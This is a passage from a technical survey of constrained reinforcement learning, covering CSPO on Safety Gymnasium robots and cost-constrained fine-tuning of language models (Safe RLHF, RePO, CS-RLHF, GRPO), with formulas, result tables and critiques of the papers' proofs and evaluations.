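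### From a step to a penalty

Taking this step outright would ignore the reward. CSPO instead adds a squared penalty to the loss,

$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\,w\,[g(\theta)]_+^2,\qquad w=\frac{1}{\|\nabla g(\theta_k)\|^2},$$

where $[g]_+$ is $g$ if the policy is over the limit and zero otherwise. The setting $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the violation to remove. The algorithm computes $w$ at the current parameters $\theta_k$ and then holds it fixed, so the penalty's gradient at $\theta_k$ is $\alpha wg\,\nabla g$. One gradient step of size 1 on the penalty alone would cover exactly $\alpha$ times the shortest way back.

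The full loss is $-J+\lambda g$ plus the penalty, with gradient

$$-\nabla J+\big(\lambda+\alpha w[g]_+\big)\nabla g.$$

The bracket is an effective multiplier. Its first part, $\lambda$, follows PPO-Lagrangian's rule and builds up over many batches. The second part is present only while the constraint is violated, like the proportional term that Stooke and colleagues added to the multiplier, but its strength depends on how steeply the cost changes. Setting $\alpha=0$ gives PPO-Lagrangian, and setting $w=1$ gives a Lagrangian with an ordinary squared penalty, close to Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization (APPO, 2023).

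Suppose two policies are both over the limit by 4, but the constraint is steep at one and flat at the other. Let $\alpha=0.5$. The last two columns give the predicted fall in cost from a step of size 1 on the penalty alone.

| Constraint | $\lVert\nabla g\rVert$ | $w$ | Added multiplier | Fall in cost, CSPO | Fall in cost, $w=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep | 4 | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 2 | 32 |
| Flat | 0.5 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 0.5 |

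CSPO removes half the violation in both cases. The ordinary penalty overshoots the limit by 28 on the steep constraint and removes only an eighth of the violation on the flat one.

Now suppose the reward gradient has length 1 and points straight toward higher cost, while $\lambda$ is still zero. On the flat constraint, it raises the cost by 0.5 per unit of step size, so the violation still falls by 1.5. On the steep constraint, it raises the cost by 4, twice what the penalty removes, and the violation grows until it reaches 8. CSPO therefore makes smaller corrections where the reward gradient can raise the cost fastest, and the violation there won't shrink until $\lambda$ grows.

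### The practical algorithm

The true cost depends on the environment, so CSPO can't differentiate it directly. Instead, it replaces the reward and cost in the loss with PPO-style clipped surrogates, using a clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2. To compute $w$, CSPO also takes the gradient of the unclipped cost surrogate $\mathbb{E}[rA_C]$ at the current policy, once per batch of data.

This gradient is noisy, and dividing by its square magnifies the noise. Belouadah and colleagues add a small constant to the denominator, restrict $w$ to a fixed range, and average it with values from earlier batches. The averaging brings back a little delay, so $w$ stays too large for a while if the policy moves from a flat region to a steep one.

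The surrogate used for $w$ also lacks the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ from CPO's cost surrogate. At $\gamma=0.99$, its gradient is a hundredth of the cost's gradient, so $w$ is 10,000 times as large unless the fixed range caps it. This constant factor doesn't change how $w$ varies between flat and steep regions, but $\alpha$ is the fraction of the violation to remove only if the loss scales the violation to match the surrogate.

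Each update then makes up to ten passes over the data in batches of 512 and stops early if the KL divergence from the old policy exceeds 0.02. The stopping rule matters more here than in PPO-Lagrangian because $w$ describes the steepness only near the policy where CSPO measured it.

### What the proofs cover

The first result is that adding CSPO's penalty to the constrained problem leaves its Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) points unchanged. These are the feasible policies that satisfy the first-order conditions for a constrained optimum, and they stay the same because the penalty and its gradient are both zero at every feasible policy. This holds for any $\alpha$ and $w$, whereas P3O's hinge needs a large enough weight. The result does not show that training finds one of these points.

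For convergence, Belouadah and colleagues rely on a 2020 theorem by Lin, Jin and Jordan about alternating steps on a policy and a bounded multiplier. The number of iterations needed to come within $\epsilon$ of a stationary point is of order $1/\epsilon^6$, so halving $\epsilon$ takes 64 times as many. There are several gaps between this theorem and CSPO:

- The theorem assumes one fixed objective, but CSPO changes its objective whenever it recomputes $w$, and the proof does not account for the change.
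- The theorem needs a smooth objective, and clipping puts kinks in it.
- The proof takes a single exact gradient step per change of the multiplier, while the algorithm takes many noisy ones.
- A stationary point may be infeasible. The theorem caps the multiplier at $\lambda_{\max}$, and if this cap is too small, the policy can come to rest over the limit, as with too small a weight in P3O.

A simpler result covers the steps within one update. If $\lambda$ and $w$ are fixed and the loss is smooth, the smallest squared gradient norm over $T$ gradient steps falls in proportion to $1/T$.

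The third result is specific to safety. For a small step size $\eta$, one gradient step raises the violation by at most about

$$\eta\,\big(\delta-\alpha\,w\|\nabla g\|^2\,g\big),$$

where $\delta$ bounds how fast the reward gradient can raise the cost. Near $\theta_k$, $w\|\nabla g\|^2$ is about 1, so the violation must shrink once it exceeds roughly $\delta/\alpha$. Doubling $\alpha$ halves this threshold. In the steep example above, $\delta=4$ and $\alpha=0.5$, which gives the same threshold of 8. Below the threshold the violation may grow, and nothing in the theory bounds how much cost the agent incurs during training.

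### Three measures of recovery

Belouadah and colleagues also measure safety during training, because a final average doesn't show how the policy behaved earlier. They divide training into epochs of 20,000 steps and call an epoch safe if its average cost is within the limit.

- Violation frequency is the fraction of unsafe epochs, counted after the first 30% of training.
- Time to safety is the number of epochs from the start of a violation until the cost is back within the limit.
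- Reward preservation is the return after recovery divided by the return before it. A value of 1 means that recovery took nothing from the reward.

None of the three shows how large a violation was. Violation frequency also penalizes a policy for using its whole budget, since a policy exactly at the limit will exceed it in about half its epochs because of noise alone.

### Final scores on nine tasks

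The tests used nine Safety Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25. Five involve robots with speed limits, and the other four are the goal and button tasks for the point robot and the car. Every method trained for ten million steps on five seeds, using networks with two hidden layers of 64 units. The earlier methods ran in OmniSafe. Scores are interquartile means (averages of the middle half of the results) over the last 100 epochs.

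The table compares CSPO with four of its eleven competitors and gives costs in brackets. PPO-PID is PPO-Lagrangian with the three-term multiplier of Stooke and colleagues. C-TRPO (2025) builds the constraint into TRPO's trust region, and EPO (2024) trains a second network to shape its penalty.

| Task | CSPO | PPO-Lagrangian | PPO-PID | C-TRPO | EPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3232 (24.5) | 3134 (24.3) | 3190 (25.3) | 3043 (18.0) | 2755 (13.9) |
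| Humanoid | 6497 (18.0) | 6415 (25.5) | 6417 (26.4) | 5451 (15.9) | 5746 (13.1) |
| HalfCheetah | 2008 (15.5) | 1841 (24.6) | 2798 (24.2) | 2749 (15.3) | 2102 (10.9) |
| Hopper | 1692 (7.1) | 607 (22.6) | 1579 (21.4) | 1597 (23.2) | 1340 (12.1) |
| Swimmer | 91.4 (4.8) | 64.3 (30.5) | 67.1 (24.7) | 68.2 (16.5) | 41.9 (19.2) |
| Point, goals | 23.8 (23.7) | 21.8 (22.0) | 6.4 (25.1) | 19.3 (24.8) | 20.2 (24.6) |
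| Point, buttons | 10.2 (24.4) | 9.1 (24.1) | 1.4 (24.0) | 6.5 (28.9) | 6.4 (24.3) |
| Car, goals | 27.1 (24.0) | 27.7 (26.8) | 6.2 (24.6) | 23.1 (28.3) | 25.1 (25.2) |
| Car, buttons | 0.70 (23.4) | 0.52 (25.8) | −1.36 (32.7) | 0.65 (34.8) | 0.14 (24.2) |

CSPO was the only one of the five methods to finish under the limit on all nine tasks, though C-TRPO and EPO also did so on all the speed-limited robots. Its clear defeat was on HalfCheetah, where FOCOPS earned a return of 2871, 43% more than CSPO, at a cost of 20.3. PPO-PID and C-TRPO also beat it there by wide margins while staying within the limit.

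FOCOPS did much worse elsewhere. It exceeded the cost limit and earned less reward than CSPO on Humanoid (reward 5296, cost 26.7), Swimmer (49.5, 30.2), the point robot's goal task (15.6, 30.8) and the car's goal task (20.8, 31.0). CUP exceeded the limit on Ant (2840, 26.6) and on the point robot's button task (3.6, 30.1). P3O stayed within the limit on Hopper but earned a reward of only 1255.

CPO came close to CSPO on Humanoid, earning 6213 at a cost of 18.3, but overshot the limit on both goal tasks. PCPO stayed well within the limit on Humanoid and Ant but earned only 4706 and 1729. IPO (2020) finished over the limit on every task except HalfCheetah, despite its logarithmic barrier.

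CSPO's lead over PPO-Lagrangian is less certain than it appears from the averages, because their 95% confidence intervals for return overlap on every task except Hopper. On Swimmer, CSPO's interval is 91 ± 56. The comparison also treats any average cost above 25 as a failure. On Humanoid, this rules out PPO-Lagrangian, whose cost was 25.5 ± 0.7, and leaves CPO as the best competitor.

Belouadah and colleagues report an average improvement in return of 15.6%. Such averages depend heavily on the car's button task, where all returns are close to zero. On their conference poster, they compare CSPO with the "best baseline" on six tasks, leaving out HalfCheetah, Swimmer and the car's goal task. The average gain is 27% over those six tasks but only 6% without the button task, where the returns were 0.7 and 0.3. The poster also lists 1559 as the best competing score on Hopper, although C-TRPO earned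 1597 within the limit.

CSPO also had the advantage of using a different $\alpha$ for each type of task, 0.85 for the speed-limited robots and 0.3 for navigation, while P3O, APPO and IPO each kept one penalty weight for all nine tasks.

### How quickly each method recovered

The evidence for faster recovery is stronger. This table gives the average time to safety, in epochs.

| Task | CSPO | APPO | PPO-Lagrangian | PPO-PID | FOCOPS | CUP |
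|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5.2 | 4.6 | 14.0 | 8.9 | 24.0 | 21.4 |
| Humanoid | 4.9 | 4.2 | 9.7 | 6.5 | 8.1 | 6.3 |
| HalfCheetah | 8.2 | 3.2 | 26.3 | 9.3 | 35.7 | 30.5 |
| Hopper | 2.3 | 3.0 | 20.7 | 9.5 | 14.1 | 23.7 |
| Swimmer | 4.4 | 5.2 | 8.7 | 12.8 | 77.5 | 38.5 |
| Point, goals | 3.1 | 4.1 | 7.1 | 6.5 | 21.5 | 9.3 |
| Point, buttons | 3.7 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 9.5 | 12.2 |
| Car, goals | 4.2 | 4.4 | 7.2 | 6.1 | 39.5 | 9.9 |
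| Car, buttons | 4.5 | 5.0 | 11.8 | 12.3 | 11.4 | 10.4 |

CSPO recovered faster than PPO-Lagrangian, FOCOPS and CUP on every task. APPO was nearly as fast as CSPO, and faster on three tasks, so most of the gain probably comes from having a squared penalty and a smaller part from scaling it by steepness. APPO earned less reward than CSPO on all five speed-limited robots, both goal tasks and the point robot's button task. But the scaling isn't the only difference between the two methods, because APPO's penalty can start before the policy reaches the limit and its multiplier uses the same weight as its penalty. None of the ablations fixes $w$ at 1 in CSPO itself, which would have isolated the effect of the scaling.

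PPO-PID recovered faster than PPO-Lagrangian on seven of the nine tasks. OmniSafe's *Case Study* similarly reports that the three-term multiplier markedly reduces PPO-Lagrangian's largest violations. Here, though, PPO-PID lost most of the return on the navigation tasks. *Case Study* also reports that CUP keeps violations below the limit, which does not match CUP's results here on Ant and the point robot's button task.

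CSPO had the fewest unsafe epochs on five tasks. On Humanoid it had 101, compared with 36 for CUP and 79 for FOCOPS, and PPO-Lagrangian had fewer than CSPO on the point robot's button task. Some of these counts cannot be averages over five seeds. For example, CSPO's figure for Hopper is 13.333, which requires a number of runs divisible by three. The average may leave out runs without violations.

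The methods differ little in reward preservation. CSPO's values were within 0.01 of 1 on seven tasks, 0.96 on the point robot's button task, and 0.91 on Swimmer. PPO-Lagrangian's values dropped to about 0.81 on Swimmer and 0.82 on Hopper.

Belouadah and colleagues also compared CSPO's recovery from the flattest 30% of violations with its recovery from the steepest 30%. On Ant, recovery took 3.6 epochs in flat regions and 5.3 in steep ones; on Humanoid, 2.3 and 6.2; and on HalfCheetah, 4.2 and 7.5. They interpret the slower recovery in steep regions as deliberate caution that preserves reward. It is also consistent with the worked example, in which the reward gradient outweighs the penalty on the steep constraint.

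### Sensitivity to α and the multiplier

On the point robot's goal task, a larger $\alpha$ reduced the cost sooner but temporarily lowered the reward. Training on this task also stayed stable under several cost limits.

Choosing $\alpha$ requires some idea of how severe violations will be. Belouadah and colleagues recommend a large value when violations are likely to be sudden, as with running robots. For when the severity is unknown, they offer an automatic rule that sets $\alpha$ to the excess cost divided by the limit, capped at 1. At a limit of 25, a cost of 30 gives $\alpha=0.2$, and any cost of 50 or more gives $\alpha=1$. The rule controlled costs about as well as the fixed values but did not consistently yield more reward.

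CSPO was less sensitive than PPO-Lagrangian to the multiplier's learning rate and starting value. Starting values from 0.001 to 0.05 led to similar final results, but 0.1 made the policy too conservative, leaving part of the cost budget unused. The squared penalty can't correct this, because it is zero whenever the policy's cost is under the limit.

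## Fine-tuning language models with clipped PPO under a cost limit

Most of the experiments so far trained small networks to control simulated robots, and the simulator counted every cost exactly. A language model has billions of parameters, and nothing in its environment measures how harmful an answer is. Researchers therefore train a separate model to predict harm and treat its score as the cost. The constraint can only be as reliable as that model's predictions, and an evaluation that uses the same model can miss its errors.

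### Text generation as a CMDP

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) describes this as a CMDP. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model's probability for each token in its vocabulary. The environment adds no randomness, since the next state is the old text with the new token at the end. The episode ends when the model produces an end marker.

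During fine-tuning, each episode starts from a prompt $x$ and ends with a complete answer $y$. A reward model scores the answer's helpfulness, $R(x,y)$, and a cost model scores its harmfulness, $C(x,y)$. Both scores arrive at the last token. Without discounting, the problem is to maximize $\mathbb{E}[R]$ subject to $\mathbb{E}[C]\le d$, where the expectations are over both prompts and answers.

The reward model comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same prompt, and the model learns scores for which the probability of preferring answer $a$ to answer $b$ is $\sigma(R(a)-R(b))$, with $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. If $a$ scores 1.1 higher than $b$, this probability is 75%. It depends only on the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score would fit the comparisons equally well. Such a shift doesn't change which policy maximizes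 expected reward, but a cost limit needs a fixed zero because shifting every cost can change which policies meet the limit.

RLHF also penalizes the KL divergence from a reference model, a copy of the language model from before fine-tuning. The reference model stays fixed throughout the run, unlike a trust region, which moves with the policy. The penalty limits how far training can exploit errors in the reward model.

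### Safe RLHF's preference data and cost model

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) combined RLHF with a cost constraint. Crowdworkers first marked each answer as safe or unsafe, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence or privacy violations. They then ranked pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If a prompt asks for help with a crime, a detailed answer can rank as more helpful but less harmless than a refusal.

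This procedure follows *BeaverTails* (2023), an earlier dataset. Workers also agreed with one another more often when they ranked helpfulness and safety separately (69.0% and 66.5% of the time, respectively) than when they gave a single overall preference (61.7%). *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), which presents a later dataset of this kind, likewise reports better results from separate preferences than from a single one.

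The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model. For the cost model, suppose workers judged answer $a$ more harmful than answer $b$. Let $s$ be $+1$ for an unsafe answer and $-1$ for a safe one. The loss for the pair is

$$-\log\sigma\big(C(a)-C(b)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_aC(a)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_bC(b)\big).$$

The first term gives the more harmful answer the higher cost. The other two push the costs of unsafe answers above zero and the costs of safe ones below it, as if the workers had also compared each answer with an imaginary borderline answer whose cost is zero.

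Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024), in the conference version of *Safe RLHF*, also trained a cost model without those two terms, using the harmlessness rankings alone. It predicted only 55.4% of the safety labels correctly, compared with 95.6% for the full cost model from the same round.

### PPO-Lagrangian for tokens

Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of at most zero. They considered this too hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead. The limit $d$ was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two. (Their paper writes the limit as $-d$.)

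The policy update is PPO-Lagrangian with the loss divided by $1+\lambda$. Dai and colleagues split the KL penalty, whose weight is $\beta$, evenly between reward and cost. Let $k$ be the log of the ratio between the policy's and the reference model's probability for a token. The reward then includes $-\tfrac\beta2k$ and the cost includes $+\tfrac\beta2k$, so the combined objective, before clipping, is

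$$\frac{R-\lambda C}{1+\lambda}-\frac\beta2k.$$

The pull toward the reference model therefore keeps the same strength as $\lambda$ changes.

The multiplier follows

$$\lambda\leftarrow\lambda\,\exp\big(\alpha\lambda\,(J_C-d)\big),$$

which keeps it positive. Dai and colleagues write that it quickly reflects any change in harm, but this depends on its size. With $\alpha=0.04$ and an excess cost of 1, a multiplier of 1 rises by 0.041, while a multiplier of 0.1 rises by only 0.0004. After a long safe period the multiplier may be small and slow to respond. The algorithm also estimates $J_C$ with a moving average, which adds to the delay.

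The printed loss clips the cost term incorrectly. It takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, as PPO does for reward, even though the cost should be lowered. As a result, when a token has a positive cost advantage, the loss keeps lowering its probability once the probability ratio is below the clipping range, but stops when the ratio is above the range, where the token most needs correcting. P3O avoids this by taking the maximum, and combining the reward and cost advantages before clipping would also work. The published formulas for RePO and CS-RLHF, the two later methods described below, use the same minimum, and the CS-RLHF formula also gives the cost term the wrong sign. All three methods whose formulas use the minimum did make models safer, so their code may well differ from the formulas.

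Training needs six networks: the policy, the reference model, the reward model, the cost model, and separate value networks for reward and cost. Group-based training, described in the next section, does not use the value networks.

### Three rounds of training

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a model with seven billion parameters that had learned to follow instructions but still gave many harmful answers. They ran three rounds of the procedure, which produced Beaver-v1, v2 and v3. In each round, they collected answers from the latest model, gathered new labels, and trained new reward and cost models. From the second round on, they also attacked the model with difficult prompts and added the successful attacks to the data.

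On the evaluation prompts, crowdworkers marked 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers as harmful but only 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. Based on human judges' pairwise comparisons, Beaver-v3's Elo rating was 364 points higher for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. These leads correspond to expected win rates of about 89% and 80%. GPT-4 gave similar ratings.

People labelled the answers, so the fall in harmful answers doesn't depend on the cost model's scores, but it does depend on the labelling rules that also shaped that model's training data. Every round added new data and new attack prompts, so the overall gain can't be credited to the constraint alone. *BeaverTails* shows a similar fall in cost after Safe RLHF, but it used a fixed cost model to score the answers. If the policy was trained against that model, the fall mainly shows that the optimizer lowered the cost it was set to lower.

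Classifying answers as safe or unsafe also became harder as the policy improved. In the first round, both answers were unsafe in 13,687 of 31,335 pairs. By the third round, this was true of 1,973 of 33,300 pairs, and about 89% of all answers were safe. The third cost model classified 85.9% of its test answers correctly. If the test data had the same share of safe answers, labelling every answer safe would have been more accurate, but useless as a cost because it would not distinguish safe answers from unsafe ones.

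Dai and colleagues also compared Safe RLHF's changing multiplier with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Training with extreme weights sacrificed one goal for the other, and GPT-4 judged the results worse than Safe RLHF's even for weights of 1 and 2. If training were exact, a fixed weight $\nu>0$ would give a policy that maximizes $R-\nu C$, which could not do worse than another policy on both average reward and average cost, at least when both stay equally close to the reference model. Safe RLHF's advantage must therefore come from how training proceeds, or from differences between GPT-4's judgment and the scores of the reward and cost models.

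*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee about how likely the trained model is to satisfy its constraint.

### When safe answers pay for unsafe ones

A model can satisfy a limit on average cost and still give many harmful answers. In an example from *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, by Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), a model's answer to one prompt has a cost of −10 and its answer to another has a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero even though the second answer is unsafe. They call this "safety compensation".

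The problem is worse here than for the robots because a cost model's scores can be far below zero, so one very cautious refusal can offset the cost of several harmful answers to other people. A robot's collisions have a cost of zero or more, so a careful episode can only leave its own share of the budget unused.

In one experiment, Peng and colleagues started from a model whose average cost was already under the limit but whose answers were unsafe nearly half the time. Training with a constraint on average cost didn't make the model safer, but their method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), steadily reduced the number of unsafe answers.

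RePO replaces each answer's cost with $C^+=\max(0,C)$, so a safe answer counts as zero however low its score. It then solves

$$\min_\pi\max_{\lambda\ge0}\;-\mathbb{E}[R]+\beta D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[C^+].$$

Peng and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to requiring $C\le0$ for every answer. If the policy can produce any unsafe answer, $\mathbb{E}[C^+]$ is positive, so the maximum over $\lambda$ is infinite. If it can't, the last term is zero. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a finite $\lambda$ is enough or that training finds the solution.

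### A multiplier that never falls

Since $C^+$ is never negative, no policy can be strictly under a limit of zero. Slater's condition therefore fails, and the optimal multiplier may be infinite. An infinite multiplier is almost certain for language models, because they give every token, and therefore every harmful answer, a nonzero probability. For a fixed $\lambda$, the ideal policy multiplies the reference model's probabilities by $\exp((R-\lambda C^+)/\beta)$, up to normalization. Raising $\lambda$ can make harmful answers extremely rare but never impossible. With $\beta=0.1$, the value in Safe RLHF, raising $\lambda$ by 0.014 halves the odds of an answer with a cost of 5 relative to a safe one.

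RePO's multiplier $\lambda$ rises by $\alpha$ times the batch average of $C^+$ and never decreases. For the answers with costs −10 and 5, it rises by $2.5\alpha$, while PPO-Lagrangian would lower its multiplier. Peng and colleagues cap $\lambda$, so the practical algorithm solves a problem with a finite penalty.

The policy update treats the answers in a batch differently:

- A safe answer contributes only PPO's clipped reward objective, $L_r$.
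- An unsafe answer contributes $(L_r-\lambda L_c)/(1+\lambda)$, where $L_c$ is the clipped cost objective.

Peng and colleagues split the batch because they can't rectify a cost advantage directly. An answer with a negative cost advantage has a lower cost than average but may still be unsafe. The split only approximates the gradient of the rectified objective, since the advantages still come from the original costs.

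RePO classifies each answer as safe or unsafe and keeps a multiplier $\lambda$, whereas CRPO, despite its similar name, picks a single goal for each update. The two methods become more similar if $\lambda$ grows very large, because an unsafe answer then contributes almost nothing but its cost term.

### RePO on Alpaca-7B and Llama 3.2-3B

Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO (2024), which trains on safety and helpfulness in turn. SACPO is one of a family of methods that fit the policy directly to preference pairs without reinforcement learning. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) adds to this approach a multiplier that changes during training.

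The first three columns of results in the table use the first-round reward and cost models from Safe RLHF, the same models used to train RePO. They give the change in average reward from the initial model, the average cost, and the share of answers with a cost of at most zero. The last two columns use GPT-4 as the judge. The first shows how often GPT-4 preferred the new model's answer and how often it preferred the initial model's, and the second shows the share of answers it rated safe.

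| Initial model | Method | Reward change | Average cost | Safe, cost model | GPT-4 prefers new / initial | Safe, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | – | 23.7% |
| | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 50.8% / 8.7% | 51.2% |
| | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% | 63.2% / 18.2% | 59.5% |
| | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 67.6% / 8.0% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | None | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | – | 22.0% |
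| | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 44.0% / 23.1% | 45.9% |
| | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7% | 40.7% / 30.8% | 25.0% |
| | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 65.3% / 9.5% | 68.6% |

RePO had the highest share of safe answers for both models under every judge. Safe RLHF's results also show that a model with a low average cost can still give unsafe answers. On Llama 3.2-3B, its average cost was −6.92, but the same cost model rated 23% of its answers unsafe.

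GPT-4 rated far fewer answers safe than the cost model did. Part of the gap may come from the prompts, since most of those used in the GPT-4 evaluation came from other datasets. But the two evaluations also rank the methods differently. On Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF beats SACPO by ten percentage points according to the cost model and loses by eight according to GPT-4. Safe RLHF, unlike SACPO, optimizes a cost model's score, so the cost model probably overrates policies trained against such a score. The same bias should help RePO in the first three columns, so GPT-4's ratings are better evidence for it.

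Peng and colleagues treat the comparison with Safe RLHF as a test of rectification alone, but for Alpaca-7B they used a Safe RLHF model that its developers had already released. RePO's multiplier also never falls, which, like rectification, makes RePO stricter. The table doesn't rule out that a lower cost limit could have given Safe RLHF a similar share of safe answers.

### CS-RLHF's fixed penalty and classifier

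Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, keep the average constraint but remove the multiplier. Their method, CS-RLHF, maximizes

$$J_R-\lambda\max(0,\,J_C-d)$$

with a fixed $\lambda$. This is P3O's hinge penalty, which can recover the constrained solution at a finite weight. In each batch, the algorithm adds the cost term only if the average cost exceeds the limit.

CS-RLHF also uses a new cost model, a classifier that estimates the probability that an answer is unsafe. Pandit and colleagues built it by fine-tuning the last six layers of Llama-2-7B-chat on 2,500 labelled prompts and answers. They count any answer that could help with misuse as unsafe, whatever the user's intentions. The data include harmless answers with alarming words, such as a lesson on ethical hacking, so that the classifier does not learn to react to keywords.

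Keeping the cost between 0 and 1 limits how much a very safe answer can offset harmful ones, but some offsetting is still possible. The settings list thresholds of −0.4 and −0.5, presumably meaning limits of 0.4 and 0.5. At a limit of 0.4, the penalty stays off even if 40% of answers are certainly harmful and the rest certainly safe. The trained models did much better than this. As with P3O, a large penalty weight and noisy batch averages can push the cost well below the limit.

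Pandit and colleagues also argue that Safe RLHF's cost model is flawed by design. With $k$ answers to a prompt, there are $k(k-1)/2$ comparisons but only $k$ safety labels, so the comparisons could outweigh the labels. In their example, a safe answer with a score of −0.9 is compared with a slightly less safe one, and having five answers raises the second answer's score to about 0.1, which counts as unsafe. But Safe RLHF's loss repeats the label terms for every comparison, so the number of label terms grows in proportion to the number of comparisons. With one label term per comparison, the score that minimizes the loss for the second answer is −0.45, which correctly counts as safe.

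In their comparison on 1,000 test answers from Safe RLHF's data, the older cost model caught all 534 unsafe answers but also flagged 422 of the 466 safe ones, for an overall accuracy of 58%. The new classifier, retrained on Safe RLHF's data, got 97% right. Dai and colleagues measured between 85% and 96% accuracy for the older model in their own tests. Such a large difference suggests a problem with how the older model was used in the comparison, perhaps a different text format or score scale.

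### How much each change contributed

Pandit and colleagues tested every combination of cost model and training method on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. Humans and WildGuard, an external safety classifier, evaluated the answers.

| Cost model | Training method | Safe, people | Safe and helpful, people | Safe, WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Multiplier | 57.0% | 47.0% | 53.0% |
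| Safe RLHF | Fixed hinge | 67.5% | 62.5% | 63.5% |
| CS-RLHF | Multiplier | 71.0% | 64.5% | 68.0% |
| CS-RLHF | Fixed hinge | 91.5% | 85.5% | 93.5% |

The new cost model alone raised the share of safe answers by 14 points, and the hinge alone raised it by 10.5. Together they raised it by 34.5 points. The pattern was the same in an ablation on the researchers' own prompts, where safe answers rose from 64.0% to 93.6%. Neither judge in the table is the cost model used to train the policy, so these results are much more convincing than a lower cost score would be. The human evaluators may still have applied the strict labelling rule behind the classifier, but WildGuard's close agreement makes this a smaller concern.

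The gap between the methods is wider in the classifier's own ratings. On a separate set of 120 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request as an innocent one, the classifier rated 106 of CS-RLHF's answers safe but only 22 (18%) of Safe RLHF's. People rated 57% of Safe RLHF's answers safe on JailbreakBench, but the prompts differ, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the classifier.

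CS-RLHF's gains were smaller when people compared responses directly on 1,172 prompts. Counting each tie as half a win, its win rate against Safe RLHF was 59% on harmlessness and 54% on helpfulness. Against SACPO, its win rate was 52% on harmlessness and 60% on helpfulness.

### What "certifiable" covers

The main theorem is that if $\lambda\ge R_{\max}/\epsilon$, where $R_{\max}$ bounds the size of the reward, an optimal policy for the penalized problem has at least as high a reward as the best feasible policy and exceeds the cost limit by at most $\epsilon$. The proof assumes that the best feasible policy has a non-negative reward. This assumption is missing from the theorem's statement, and it may not hold when the reward comes from a reward model. Without it, the weight $\lambda$ has to be at least $2R_{\max}/\epsilon$.

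Pandit and colleagues instead tried several values of $\lambda$ and chose 20. With values between 3 and 10, the classifier still scored many answers to jailbreak prompts as unsafe. With a value of 30, it scored every answer as safe, but many answers became less helpful.

At $\lambda=20$, the theorem may guarantee very little. The training settings clip scores at 50, and with $R_{\max}=50$ the corrected bound allows the cost to exceed its limit by 5, even though the cost is a probability and cannot exceed 1. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best possible policy, and it limits only the average score from the cost model.

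A second guarantee applies to individual answers. For each prompt, the system generates $N$ candidates and picks the one with the highest value of $R-\lambda\max(0,C-d)$. If at least one candidate is within the limit and $\lambda$ meets the same condition as before, the chosen answer exceeds the limit by at most $\epsilon$. Discarding every candidate over the limit would give a stronger guarantee and would not require $\lambda$. If all the candidates are over the limit, neither rule can produce an answer within it.

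In a test on 80 prompts with ten candidate answers each, a human expert judged 76 of the answers chosen by CS-RLHF safe, compared with 49 of those chosen by Safe RLHF. Adding candidates makes it more likely that at least one is safe, but also that the cost model wrongly scores a harmful one as safe, which the system may then pick. Pandit and colleagues' error bound for this procedure grows with the number of candidates, $N$.

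## Constrained GRPO: cost limits when advantages are computed within a group of answers

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, saves memory and computation by omitting the value networks that Safe RLHF needs. Instead, it samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's score with the others. However, this comparison also rescales the scores, which can stop a Lagrange multiplier from having any effect.

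### Comparing answers to one prompt

For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of $G$ answers and gives answer $i$ a score $S_i$. The answer's advantage is

$$A_i=\frac{S_i-\bar S}{\sigma_S},$$

where $\bar S$ is the group's mean score and $\sigma_S$ its standard deviation. If two of four answers to a maths problem are correct, with scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. GRPO then maximizes PPO's clipped objective, usually with a KL penalty toward a reference model.

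If all the answers in a group score the same, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

### How standardization cancels the multiplier

The simplest way to add a cost limit is to score each answer by $r-\lambda c$, its reward minus the multiplier times its cost. Suppose four answers have equal rewards and only the last is harmful, with costs of 0, 0, 0 and 1. The safe answers score $\lambda/4$ above the group's mean and the harmful one $3\lambda/4$ below it. Dividing by the standard deviation, about $0.43\lambda$, cancels $\lambda$, so the advantages are 0.58 for each safe answer and −1.73 for the harmful one, whether $\lambda$ is 0.01 or 100.

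At $\lambda=0$ all four advantages are zero, and every positive $\lambda$ has the same effect. If costs stay over the limit, the usual rule keeps raising $\lambda$, but this doesn't push the policy any harder away from harmful answers.

When rewards differ within a group, the multiplier does have some effect. For example, the three-speed robot might make four choices, going fast once, medium once and slow twice. The table gives the advantage of each speed.

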